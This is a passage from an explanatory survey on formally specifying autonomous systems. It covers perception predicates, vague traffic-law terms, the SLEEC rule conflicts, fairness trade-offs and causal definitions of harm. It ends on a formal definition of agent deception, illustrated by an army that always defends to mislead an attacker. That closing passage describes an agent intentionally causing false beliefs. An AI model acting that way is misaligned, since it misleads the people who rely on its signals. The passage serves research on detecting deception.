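The thresholds also depend on the images, so a manufacturer with a different camera would have to repeat the experiment. For the low-resolution set, both frost thresholds were 0.61. A larger experiment could detect smaller drops in human performance, which would tend to lower the thresholds.

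People are not always a more accurate standard than models. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), people were 87% accurate on negative examples from real traffic, while all eight models were at least 91% accurate.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

Seshia and colleagues recommend leaving the network unspecified and writing a requirement for the complete vehicle. For the emergency brake, Seshia gives

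G (dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ),

where the ego vehicle is the car under test and Δ is the minimum distance. The formula does not mention images at all. It needs one correction, because a person who walks up to the parked car would violate it. The 2017 paper limits the requirement to a car in motion, which gives G (moving → dist > Δ).

This approach distinguishes errors by their consequences. In simulations of the brake, some of the network's image misclassifications were harmless, while another could have caused a collision. A specification for the network alone would have counted them all equally.

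The concept of a pedestrian is still needed in the environment model, which has to state what counts as an object and what objects look like to the camera. *Patronus* shows how the definition of objects can go wrong even with perfect perception. Its simulator labelled everything as either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and bicycles counted as vehicles, so the system's rules for vulnerable road users did not apply to cyclists.

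Specifying what objects look like is harder. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify an emergency brake that must stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They replace the camera with a small neural network that generates an image for each combination of distance, speed and conditions such as lighting. They then divide distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and try to prove for each cell that the car always stops in time, whichever of these images the controller receives.

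For colour images, they proved this for 4,677 cells and found a failure in 3,498. The other 1,825 were still open, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them. Most of the failures probably have little to do with vision, because with the researchers' braking constants the car cannot stop in time from about 31% of the whole range, even at full braking.

The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects those images to the ones the camera records. They trained the generator on simulated images. In these proofs, "an obstacle 20 metres ahead" effectively means any image the generator produces for a distance of 20 metres.

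### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues replace the missing definition with another network. They train a detector g that only recognises stop signs, and require of the driving network f that

g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

for every image x. Both sides are now computations on the same pixels, so existing verification tools can handle the formula.

A successful proof establishes that f slows down whenever g reports a stop sign, so f can miss a stop sign only if g misses it too. If tests on labelled images show that g misses at most 1% of stop signs, then f also misses at most 1% of stop signs in images of the same kind. This guarantee is useful, but it depends entirely on the quality of g, which engineers still have to establish by testing. If g is good enough to serve as the definition and runs fast enough, they could also install it in the car and have the car brake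 whenever g reports a sign.

If the proof fails, the counterexample may come from an error in g. Xie and colleagues advise training the two networks on different data, and preferably with different designs, to avoid shared systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

They proved a simpler version of the property for all their traffic-sign classifiers, on images of 16 by 16 pixels. For handwritten digits, every check that finished found a counterexample. They attribute the successful proofs to the low resolution. But a detector that never answers "yes" would also satisfy the formula, and the proof alone does not rule out such a detector.

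Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their definitions from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors, and a matching image and caption point in similar directions. A formula such as

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

requires that whenever a classifier reports a truck, its internal representation is closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. To compare the two models, the researchers learn a map from the classifier's vectors to CLIP's. They state that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning that this map gives to the concepts, and the map is imperfect. In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, but after translation the classifier's representation of the same image counted as a ship.

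### Vision-language models as predicates

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so an engineer can write a proposition in English and have the model evaluate it. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the system gives the model a proposition's name, such as *NoObjectsOnTopTable*, and a description of the table. The model answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system treats "unknown" as "false". This is cautious for a robot that tidies tables, because the robot will not assume that a table is clear when the model is unsure. With a proposition such as *pedestrian_ahead*, however, the same convention would let a self-driving car drive on whenever the model was unsure.

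The accuracy of such predicates varies with the concept. *NePTune* (2025) tests three models on simple synthetic scenes and reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. The best model scored between 0.98 and 1 on every colour but 0.87 on "behind". For "same size", the three models' scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The small models in the traffic study sometimes missed pedestrians less than 20 metres away. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better, but any errors a model still makes carry over into formulas that use its answers.

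A proposition can be defined with example images instead of words. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of example images and a distance threshold. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and the proposition is true if the current camera image's vector is within the threshold distance of at least one example vector. In one case, the examples showed a robot's gripper not holding an object, and the threshold was 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest example rose from 0.327 to 0.427, so "always not holding" became false at the last frame, when the gripper had in fact grasped the object.

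On recordings of real robots, these predicates reached an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. The comparison covered only five tasks, and larger models might do better. Engineers also have to choose the threshold. In a simulated driving task, a more cautious threshold raised the share of true cases detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 87% to 79%. The method also fails when the network represents different situations similarly, and engineers cannot easily see this from the formula.

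Some researchers attach a statistical guarantee to the predicates. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) estimates from images how far a situation is from violating a rule, and calibrates these estimates once for a whole family of temporal formulas. On real driving data from Waymo, the estimates were reliable as often as guaranteed. Such calibration requires cases in which the true values are known from another source.

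Other work guarantees only the reasoning that follows perception. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a model describes its findings in a medical image and proposes a diagnosis, and a logic solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under rules that clinicians have reviewed. This check can catch a diagnosis that the findings do not support. But if the model reports a sign of fluid around the lungs that is not in the image, the diagnosis can follow from the findings and still be wrong.

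## Requirements with vague or disputed terms

Even if the warehouse robot always knew exactly where everyone was, its engineers would still have to decide what counts as considerate behaviour. People apply words like "considerate", "reasonable" and "fair" by judgement. Such words are hard to define formally for at least four reasons, and a definition that addresses one may not address the others.

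### Why some words resist definition

A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Three metres is a considerate distance for a robot to keep when passing a worker and ten centimetres is not, but no exact distance separates the two. An engineer can still set a threshold of one metre. This threshold will treat some nearly identical cases differently, but it will get the clear cases right.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for a different problem, which arises when a case nobody foresaw leaves people unsure whether a word applies. He thought that more exact rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers roller skates or a toy car. If a council defined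 a vehicle as anything over 20 kilograms with wheels and a motor, the rule would be exact, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs.

Sometimes the word clearly applies and the rule still gives the wrong result. An ambulance is a vehicle, so the council needs an exception for ambulances, and another for the lorry that delivers new trees. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. For example, properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A driver may not cross the line to identify an offender whose offence had no harmful consequences. Another rule allows drivers to cross "only in exceptional cases", without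 listing the cases.

Finally, people may disagree about what a word should mean. If two managers have exact but different definitions of "fair", making the definitions more precise will not settle their dispute.

### Goals that a design meets well enough

Requirements engineers treat requirements that contain such words separately from ordinary goals. In 1992 John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a framework for non-functional requirements, many of which have no clear test for when a system satisfies them. Engineers now call these requirements softgoals. A design that meets a softgoal well enough is said to "satisfice" it, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Engineers record which design decisions help or hurt a softgoal, and why, instead of proving that the design satisfies it.

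For the warehouse robot, "be considerate" might break down into not startling people, not blocking their way and not making too much noise. If the robot chimes at every corner, it will startle fewer people but make more noise. If it slows down near people, it will be quieter and less startling but deliver fewer parcels. After weighing these effects, the engineers might settle on

G (d < 2 → v ≤ 0.5),

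where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and v is the robot's speed in metres per second.

A verifier can check this condition. But Zave and Jackson also ask for a proof that the specification and the domain assumptions entail the requirement, and no such proof is possible here because "considerate" has no formal version to derive. The engineers can only document their reasons for thinking the condition helps. A robot that follows one worker all day at a distance of 2.1 metres satisfies the formula, but the worker is unlikely to call it considerate. The operator can add a rule against following people, but workers may then complain about some other behaviour.

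### A safe-distance rule with numbers

The best-studied attempts to formalise rules written for people concern traffic law, which is a favourable case. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of Dutch law, Prakken notes that traffic is relatively simple and predictable. Its rules are fairly concrete because people have to coordinate safely and quickly.

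The German Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers, as a rule, to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised this and eight other motorway rules. They used the regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and they restated each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers could check, before they wrote the formula. In slightly simplified notation, the safe-distance rule for each other vehicle is

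G (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut_in ∧ Y ¬cut_in) → safe_gap).

O[0,3] φ means that φ held at some time in the last three seconds, and Y means "at the previous step". The negated part therefore suspends the rule for three seconds after the other vehicle starts to cut in, which gives the car behind time to restore the gap.

The gap is safe if it is larger than

d_safe = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v·t.

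Here v is the rear car's speed, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the front car's speed and strongest braking. The formula takes the distance the rear car travels during its reaction time and adds the difference between the two cars' braking distances.

Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the safe distance is 65.2 − 62.1 + 10.8, which is about 14 metres. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 65 metres here, and fines start below half of that, at 32.5 metres. A car that keeps a steady 15 metres therefore satisfies the formula, but its driver risks a fine. That distance may still be enough to prevent a collision for an automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and has excellent brakes.

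The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, published in 2017 by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, use a similar formula with more cautious assumptions. Under these assumptions, the rear car may accelerate during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. With the same reaction time, an acceleration of 2 m/s², moderate braking of 5 m/s² and hard braking of 10 m/s², the distance at 130 km/h is about 80 metres.

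RSS also requires cars not to cut in recklessly, to give right of way rather than take it, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. Its designers argue that there would be no collisions if every road user followed these rules. They leave regulators to set the constants. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) bases its definition of a dangerous situation on the RSS distance, but notes that the formulas would work with other safety measures.

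### What the motorway rules leave out

Several vague phrases needed a number before a program could check them. Maierhofer and colleagues list the numbers as "user-defined" parameters.

| Phrase in the rules | Value used in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | 54 km/h or more below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Passing slow traffic on its right at a "slightly higher" speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
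| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Braking abruptly | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |

Some of these limits have legal support. For instance, German courts have also used 20 km/h as the limit for passing on the right. Other limits, such as the one for abrupt braking, seem to be the researchers' own choice.

The formulas omit or narrow other phrases. The regulation lets drivers pass a slow queue on its right only at a slightly higher speed "and with utmost caution", but the formula covers only the speed. The words "as a rule" in the safe-distance provision became a single exception, for vehicles that cut in. The regulation opens by requiring constant care and mutual consideration from everyone on the road. None of the nine formulas includes this duty, which is close to what the warehouse operator wants from the robot.

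Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. They found that 62.9% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limits, and 36.6% obeyed all eight rules. Most drivers may have broken the law within those few seconds, or the formulas may be stricter than the law in places, since the speed rule also includes limits based on how far a car can see and how gently it can slow down. The recordings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

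Definitions written in precise notation can also contain mistakes. The published definition of unnecessary braking uses "if … then" where the researchers must have meant "and". Read literally, it counts every car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. The program presumably used the intended version, since 94.9% of vehicles passed.

Keeping a number separate from the rule that uses it can limit the damage if the number is wrong. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first write a rule with abstract terms such as "safe distance" and then make each term concrete in a separate, verified step. If a court or regulator changes the distance, the structure of the rule can stay the same.

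### Exceptions and conflicting duties

Prakken thinks logic can handle much of the structure of traffic law. Dutch law states explicitly which rules take priority. For example, an officer's instructions override traffic signs. A program can turn these priorities into a list of exceptions to each rule. Suppose drivers must keep right, but need not do so in a motorway traffic jam. The formal version becomes "keep right unless there is a motorway traffic jam, or an officer indicates otherwise, or …".

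Completing that list is the difficult part, because one exception could apply in any situation. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, and it overrides the specific rules whenever following them would do either. Prakken objects that a system using rule-based logic cannot recognise the need for a new exception unless somebody has already programmed it in. He also doubts that a car could learn when to make exceptions from past judgments, because the relevant Dutch cases are too few and too inconsistent.

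His more modest proposal is that a car needs only a policy that complies with a vague term, not the term's full legal meaning. Instead of working out the shortest lawful following distance, a manufacturer could have its cars stay 70 metres behind the car ahead at 130 km/h. This avoids the borderline cases, but it works only if driving cautiously doesn't itself break the law. Google limited its test cars to 25 mph for safety, and Californian police stopped one that was holding up a long queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Prakken notes that the same behaviour would violate Article 5 in the Netherlands, under which a car must be neither dangerous nor obstructive, and both of those terms are vague.

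Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe two ways to make formal rules less rigid. One is the robustness score of signal temporal logic, though somebody still has to choose the "sufficient" distance at which the score is zero. The other is a "rulebook", which ranks the rules so that, for example, a car may cross a line to avoid a collision. The ranking resolves conflicts between the rules in the rulebook, provided people agree on it.

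Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled as long as other road users do not break the rules. This is plausible for rules with a settled formal version, but it does not cover a duty like the one in Article 5, whose requirements a court may decide only afterwards.

### Translating the law with language models

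Researchers now use language models to do some of the formalisation. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their 20 court-derived rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model translated 15 rules correctly when the prompt made it first identify the parts of each rule and describe the traffic scene, and 12 with a simpler prompt that included worked examples. In one error, the model changed "straight ahead or turning left" to "straight ahead *and* turning left".

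Newer models than GPT-4.1 would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot extract a number from a text that does not contain one. Zin and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 often turned vague phrases into predicates such as *safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)* without defining "safe". Such predicates are faithful to the law, but no car can execute them. The evaluators also accepted the translation of the rule about "exceptional cases", so a translation can count as correct without defining the vague term.

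Finding the rules that apply is a separate task. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a small language model to match each one to features of a traffic scene, such as a T-junction. Before training, the model often assigned intersections to provisions that only mention traffic lights. Training raised the share of assigned features that were correct from 19% to 76%, and the model still found 95% of the features that applied. The system then derived driving requirements, which the researchers evaluated by how similar their text was to requirements written by people. This is a weak test of legal content, because "may stop" and "must stop" are similar texts with different legal meanings.

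Formal rules can also constrain a language model that drives a vehicle. *SanDRA* (2025) checks the model's decisions against traffic rules written as formulas, including the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues, rather than putting the rules in the prompt, where the model might misinterpret them. For the safe-distance rule, the check's reliability depends on how well the formula defines a safe distance.

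### Rules with "unless"

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, developed a language for what they call SLEEC rules, after the initials in the title. Lawyers, ethicists and psychologists helped to design it and can write rules in it themselves. One example concerns a firefighting drone that films a building:

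```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to someone is antisocial. If the temperature is above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, whether or not anybody is nearby, because the heat suggests a fire, in which case the drone may film freely. Each "unless" in the rule overrides the lines above it.

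A model checker can search a set of such rules for conflicts. In one pair, the drone must go home within one minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, and it must not go home for five minutes after sounding the alarm. The checker found this sequence:

1. The battery becomes critical at 20 °C, so the drone has 60 seconds to go home.
2. After 13 seconds it sounds the alarm, and from then on it may not go home.
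3. After another 47 seconds the deadline arrives, and nothing the drone can do satisfies both rules.

A drone that flew home immediately would avoid the problem, but the rules allow it to wait. Experts later restricted the five-minute ban to drones with a charged battery.

Five experts wrote 13 rules for the drone. A check of these rules and four sample rules found eight conflicting pairs and 22 pairs in which one rule made the other redundant. The experts confirmed that all of these were real problems, and nine rules remained after revision. A person could easily have missed some of the conflicts.

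But a consistent set of rules can still be wrong. On a summer day at 36 °C, the drone may film bystanders without any warning, because the rule treats hot weather as a fire. The language also made the experts replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times. Other vague terms ended up in the measurements. A rule for a robot that helps people dress says when it must open the curtains:

- normally, within 60 seconds of a request;
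- if the user is underdressed, it must refuse;
- if the user's distress is above "medium", it must open them after all.

The formula is exact, but another part of the system has to infer the level of distress, for instance from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2024) lists ten open challenges for autonomous systems. They include how to specify the behaviour of people who work with a system, the social side of security, the real intent behind a requirement, verifiability, explanations, and systems and specifications that change after release. Another is incompleteness. In one example, a program was to construct a controller for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall, and it reported that no such controller exists. Nobody had stated that walls do not move, which a person would have assumed without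 thinking, so the program had to allow for a wall hitting the robot.

The last of the ten is competing demands. Under the British Highway Code, for example, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can but not cut in. A formal version needs a distance that is neither too long nor too short, and reasonable drivers could disagree about what that distance is.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

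Abeywickrama and colleagues also note that many definitions of fairness conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true because they use different criteria for fairness.

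Suppose the warehouse operator's software estimates each worker's risk of a back injury within a year as either 80% or 20%. Workers with an 80% estimate move to lighter but worse-paid jobs. There are two groups of 100 workers, and the estimates describe what would happen if nobody changed jobs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| … of whom would be injured | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
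| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| … of whom would be injured | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| False positive rate: share of the uninjured rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| False negative rate: share of the injured rated low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The software is calibrated in both groups, so a rating of 80% or 20% matches the share of workers with that rating who would be injured. But it violates equal error rates, the requirement that both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Healthy workers in group A lose pay more than three times as often as those in group B, while the software misses half of the injuries in group B.

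A better program would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Let p be the share of a group that would be injured, c the share of its high-risk workers who would be injured, and m its false negative rate. The correctly flagged workers are then a share p(1 − m) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − c)/c workers flagged by mistake. Dividing the mistaken flags by the uninjured share, 1 − p, gives

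false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m).

If both groups have the same c and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ. For example, with c = 80% and m = 20%, the false positive rate is 20% in group A, where half the workers would be injured, and about 9% in group B, where 32% would be. The only exceptions are a program whose high-risk ratings are never wrong (c = 1) and one that flags none of the workers who would be injured (m = 1).

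Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016 for scores with any number of values. If the scores are calibrated, the groups can have the same average score among injured people and the same average score among uninjured people only if their injury rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

These criteria compare statistics for whole groups, whereas individual fairness compares similar people. All of them are easy to write down, and mathematics can show what we give up by choosing each one, but not which one is fair. That may depend on facts outside the formulas. For example, if group A has more injuries because the company gives it the heaviest shifts, its workers could reasonably object to losing pay even if the ratings are perfectly calibrated.

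### Who may choose

Choosing a threshold for a vague word is often legitimate. Many countries set the voting age at 18. People don't all gain political judgement at that age, but a fixed age is easy to check and the same for everyone. A speed limit settles some of the argument about what counts as driving too fast. The warehouse operator can likewise decide that considerate behaviour requires the robot to slow to half a metre per second within two metres of a person, and the formula then records that decision.

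A decision of this kind needs somebody with the authority to make it. A legislature can set a safe distance for everyone, but a manufacturer's setting does not bind a court. Prakken suggests that government and industry develop standards together, perhaps using the guidelines that insurers use to settle liability among themselves. This would be better than letting each company choose its own reaction time, though it would also affect pedestrians and cyclists, who are in neither group. In the warehouse, the operator loses money when deliveries are slow, but the staff work around the robot, so they should have a say in setting the two-metre distance.

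Getir Yaman and colleagues found a small case of this problem in the dressing robot. The robot had to call for support within a minute if the user fell and agreed to the call. But if an attempt at dressing had failed, another rule gave the user two minutes to agree to a retry before the robot could call anyone, so the robot could not always satisfy both. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so it was relaxed. The expert may well have been right, but the change means that a user who has fallen may wait longer for help.

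## Formal definitions of harm, deception and human control

People most want capable AI systems to do no harm, deceive nobody and let people switch them off. The words in these requirements are as open to dispute as "considerate", but researchers have now proposed mathematical definitions for each requirement. Most of these definitions refer to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which no record of actual events can show.

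A structural causal model can supply this missing information. It lists variables, such as whether the warehouse robot moves, whether a worker steps into the aisle and whether they collide. A function computes each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Suppose the robot has hit a worker, and we want to know what would have happened if it had waited. We work out which noise values fit the actual events, then replace the function for the robot's movement with the constant "wait". Replacing a function with a constant is called an intervention. When we recompute the other variables with the same noise, the worker still steps into the aisle, but there is no collision.

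### Harm as a comparison with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action ā. If the agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y].

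Here U is the affected person's utility, Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced, and E averages over the noise values that fit the actual events. Only losses count because of the maximum. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The causal model has three independent noise variables for whether the patient would recover untreated, whether treatment 1 fails, and whether the patient is allergic to treatment 2. The default action is no treatment.

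| Patients who … | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50% | 40% |
| recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| die, and would have died untreated | 20% | 10% |
| die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

If recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, although doctors prefer the first.

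"Counterfactual Harm" proposes making an agent avoid harm by subtracting a multiple of the harm from its utility. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. An objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward does, is not a reliable substitute. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, every such objective has an optimal policy that causes needless harm after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains.

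The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, which recovery rates cannot test. Treatment 2 would cause no harm if only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, and the harm would be 0.2 if only patients who would have recovered were allergic. A trial would find 80% recovery in every case, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment to tell the cases apart. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that data can be enough to estimate, or at least bound, the average harm from software that narrows down an expert's options, but only under certain assumptions.

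### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if

- the person's utility is below the default, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. When testing what the alternative would have led to, one may hold some of the other variables at their actual values.

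This matters when there is a backup cause. Suppose the robot crushes a worker's phone just before a forklift behind it would have done so. With waiting as the default action, Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm, because the worker would have lost the phone anyway. Most people would still say that the robot did harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition it did, because we may hold fixed that the forklift did not crush the phone, and waiting would then have saved it. Richens and colleagues also find harm with a second version of their formula, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths and can leave out the path through the forklift.

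Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive, who dies painlessly instead of under torture. People tend to see harm in the theft but not in the shooting, so the analyses of the two stories have to differ in something other than causal structure, such as the paths or the default.

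Richens and colleagues also think the rival definition classifies some harmless choices as harmful. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed the fact that this second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the rival definition counts the officer's inaction as harm even though the soldier would have died either way.

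### Failing to benefit, and the choice of default

Someone who keeps a set of golf clubs rather than giving them to a friend leaves the friend worse off than he could have been, but few people would call this harm. Both definitions can exclude this case, either by making "keep the clubs" the default action or by making the friend's utility without clubs the default utility. If a shop assistant withholds clubs that a customer has paid for, the default changes and withholding them counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips, arguing that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, but not in countries where nobody expects to tip.

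Using a single default utility can wrongly count an action as harm when two people's actions contribute to the same outcome. Suppose Alice keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve then robs him. Eve would have left Bob alone if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery, but then Alice's decision also counts as harm. Default actions avoid this problem because Alice and Eve can each have a separate default.

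However, the choice of default action needs a justification. Suppose a patient with the disease above dies untreated. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default. It would have saved the patient with a probability of 60%, so the harm is 0.6. If the only person present was a passer-by with no such duty, the default is to do nothing and the harm is 0. In both cases the person did nothing and the patient died, so the harm differs only because someone judged that the doctor had a duty and the passer-by did not.

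Beckers and colleagues also point out that if the default is the treatment that clinical guidelines prescribe, a doctor who follows them never counts as harming anyone, even a patient who has a terrible reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, and that to decide whether the doctor harmed the patient, one should compare the outcome with no treatment.

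Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a collision that would have injured him more severely. Bob thinks he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues call a harm "strict" if the alternative would not have turned out worse. The car strictly harmed Bob if the model includes the option of alerting him, but not if it includes only swerving and driving on. They trace the dispute to this choice of alternatives but do not try to settle it. Both definitions make the comparison exact, but the people who apply them have to supply the utility, the default and the causal model.

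### Doing nothing as the baseline

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme that aims to prove claims about AI systems relative to a mathematical model of their environment, as does the related proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". The programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann, gives an example of a specification that such a proof could cover: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The thesis gives no formula, and at least two are possible. Let B mean that the harmful outcome happens with the agent acting, and B₀ that it would happen if the agent did nothing.

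P(B) − P(B₀) ≤ ε

P(B and not B₀) ≤ ε

The upper formula limits how much the agent raises the overall risk, while the lower one limits the probability that it causes a bad outcome that would not otherwise have happened. Treatment 2 satisfies the upper formula even with ε = 0, because it lowers the death rate from 50% to 20%. But it violates the lower formula for any ε below 0.1, because 10% of patients die who would otherwise have lived. Engineers can estimate both terms of the upper formula from experiments, but to evaluate the lower one they need the causal model and its assumptions about individuals.

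In both versions, an agent that does nothing always passes. That is sensible for a new drug but less so for a system already in control. If a car is heading for an obstacle, "doing nothing" might mean holding the wheel still, and a car that crashes this way is no worse than the baseline. Somebody also has to choose ε. Ammann treats acceptable risk as a question for the people it affects, and the programme funds research on how they could answer it together.

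### Deception as intentionally causing a false belief

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for structural causal games, which are causal models containing several agents, each with its own utility. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned it into an automatic check. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

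1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. This is the case if the alternative would be at least as good for the agent if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

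In Sahbane and colleagues' example, S is an army that has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees which S does and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T's policy is to attack whenever S retreats.

An honest army, which retreats when weak, scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points on average. An army that always defends scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, so S always defends. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would score 3 and always defending would still score 2.9, so S would prefer honesty. By the test, S therefore intends to prevent an attack. When S is weak, T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is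 strong. S defends whatever its type is, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type. It therefore does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

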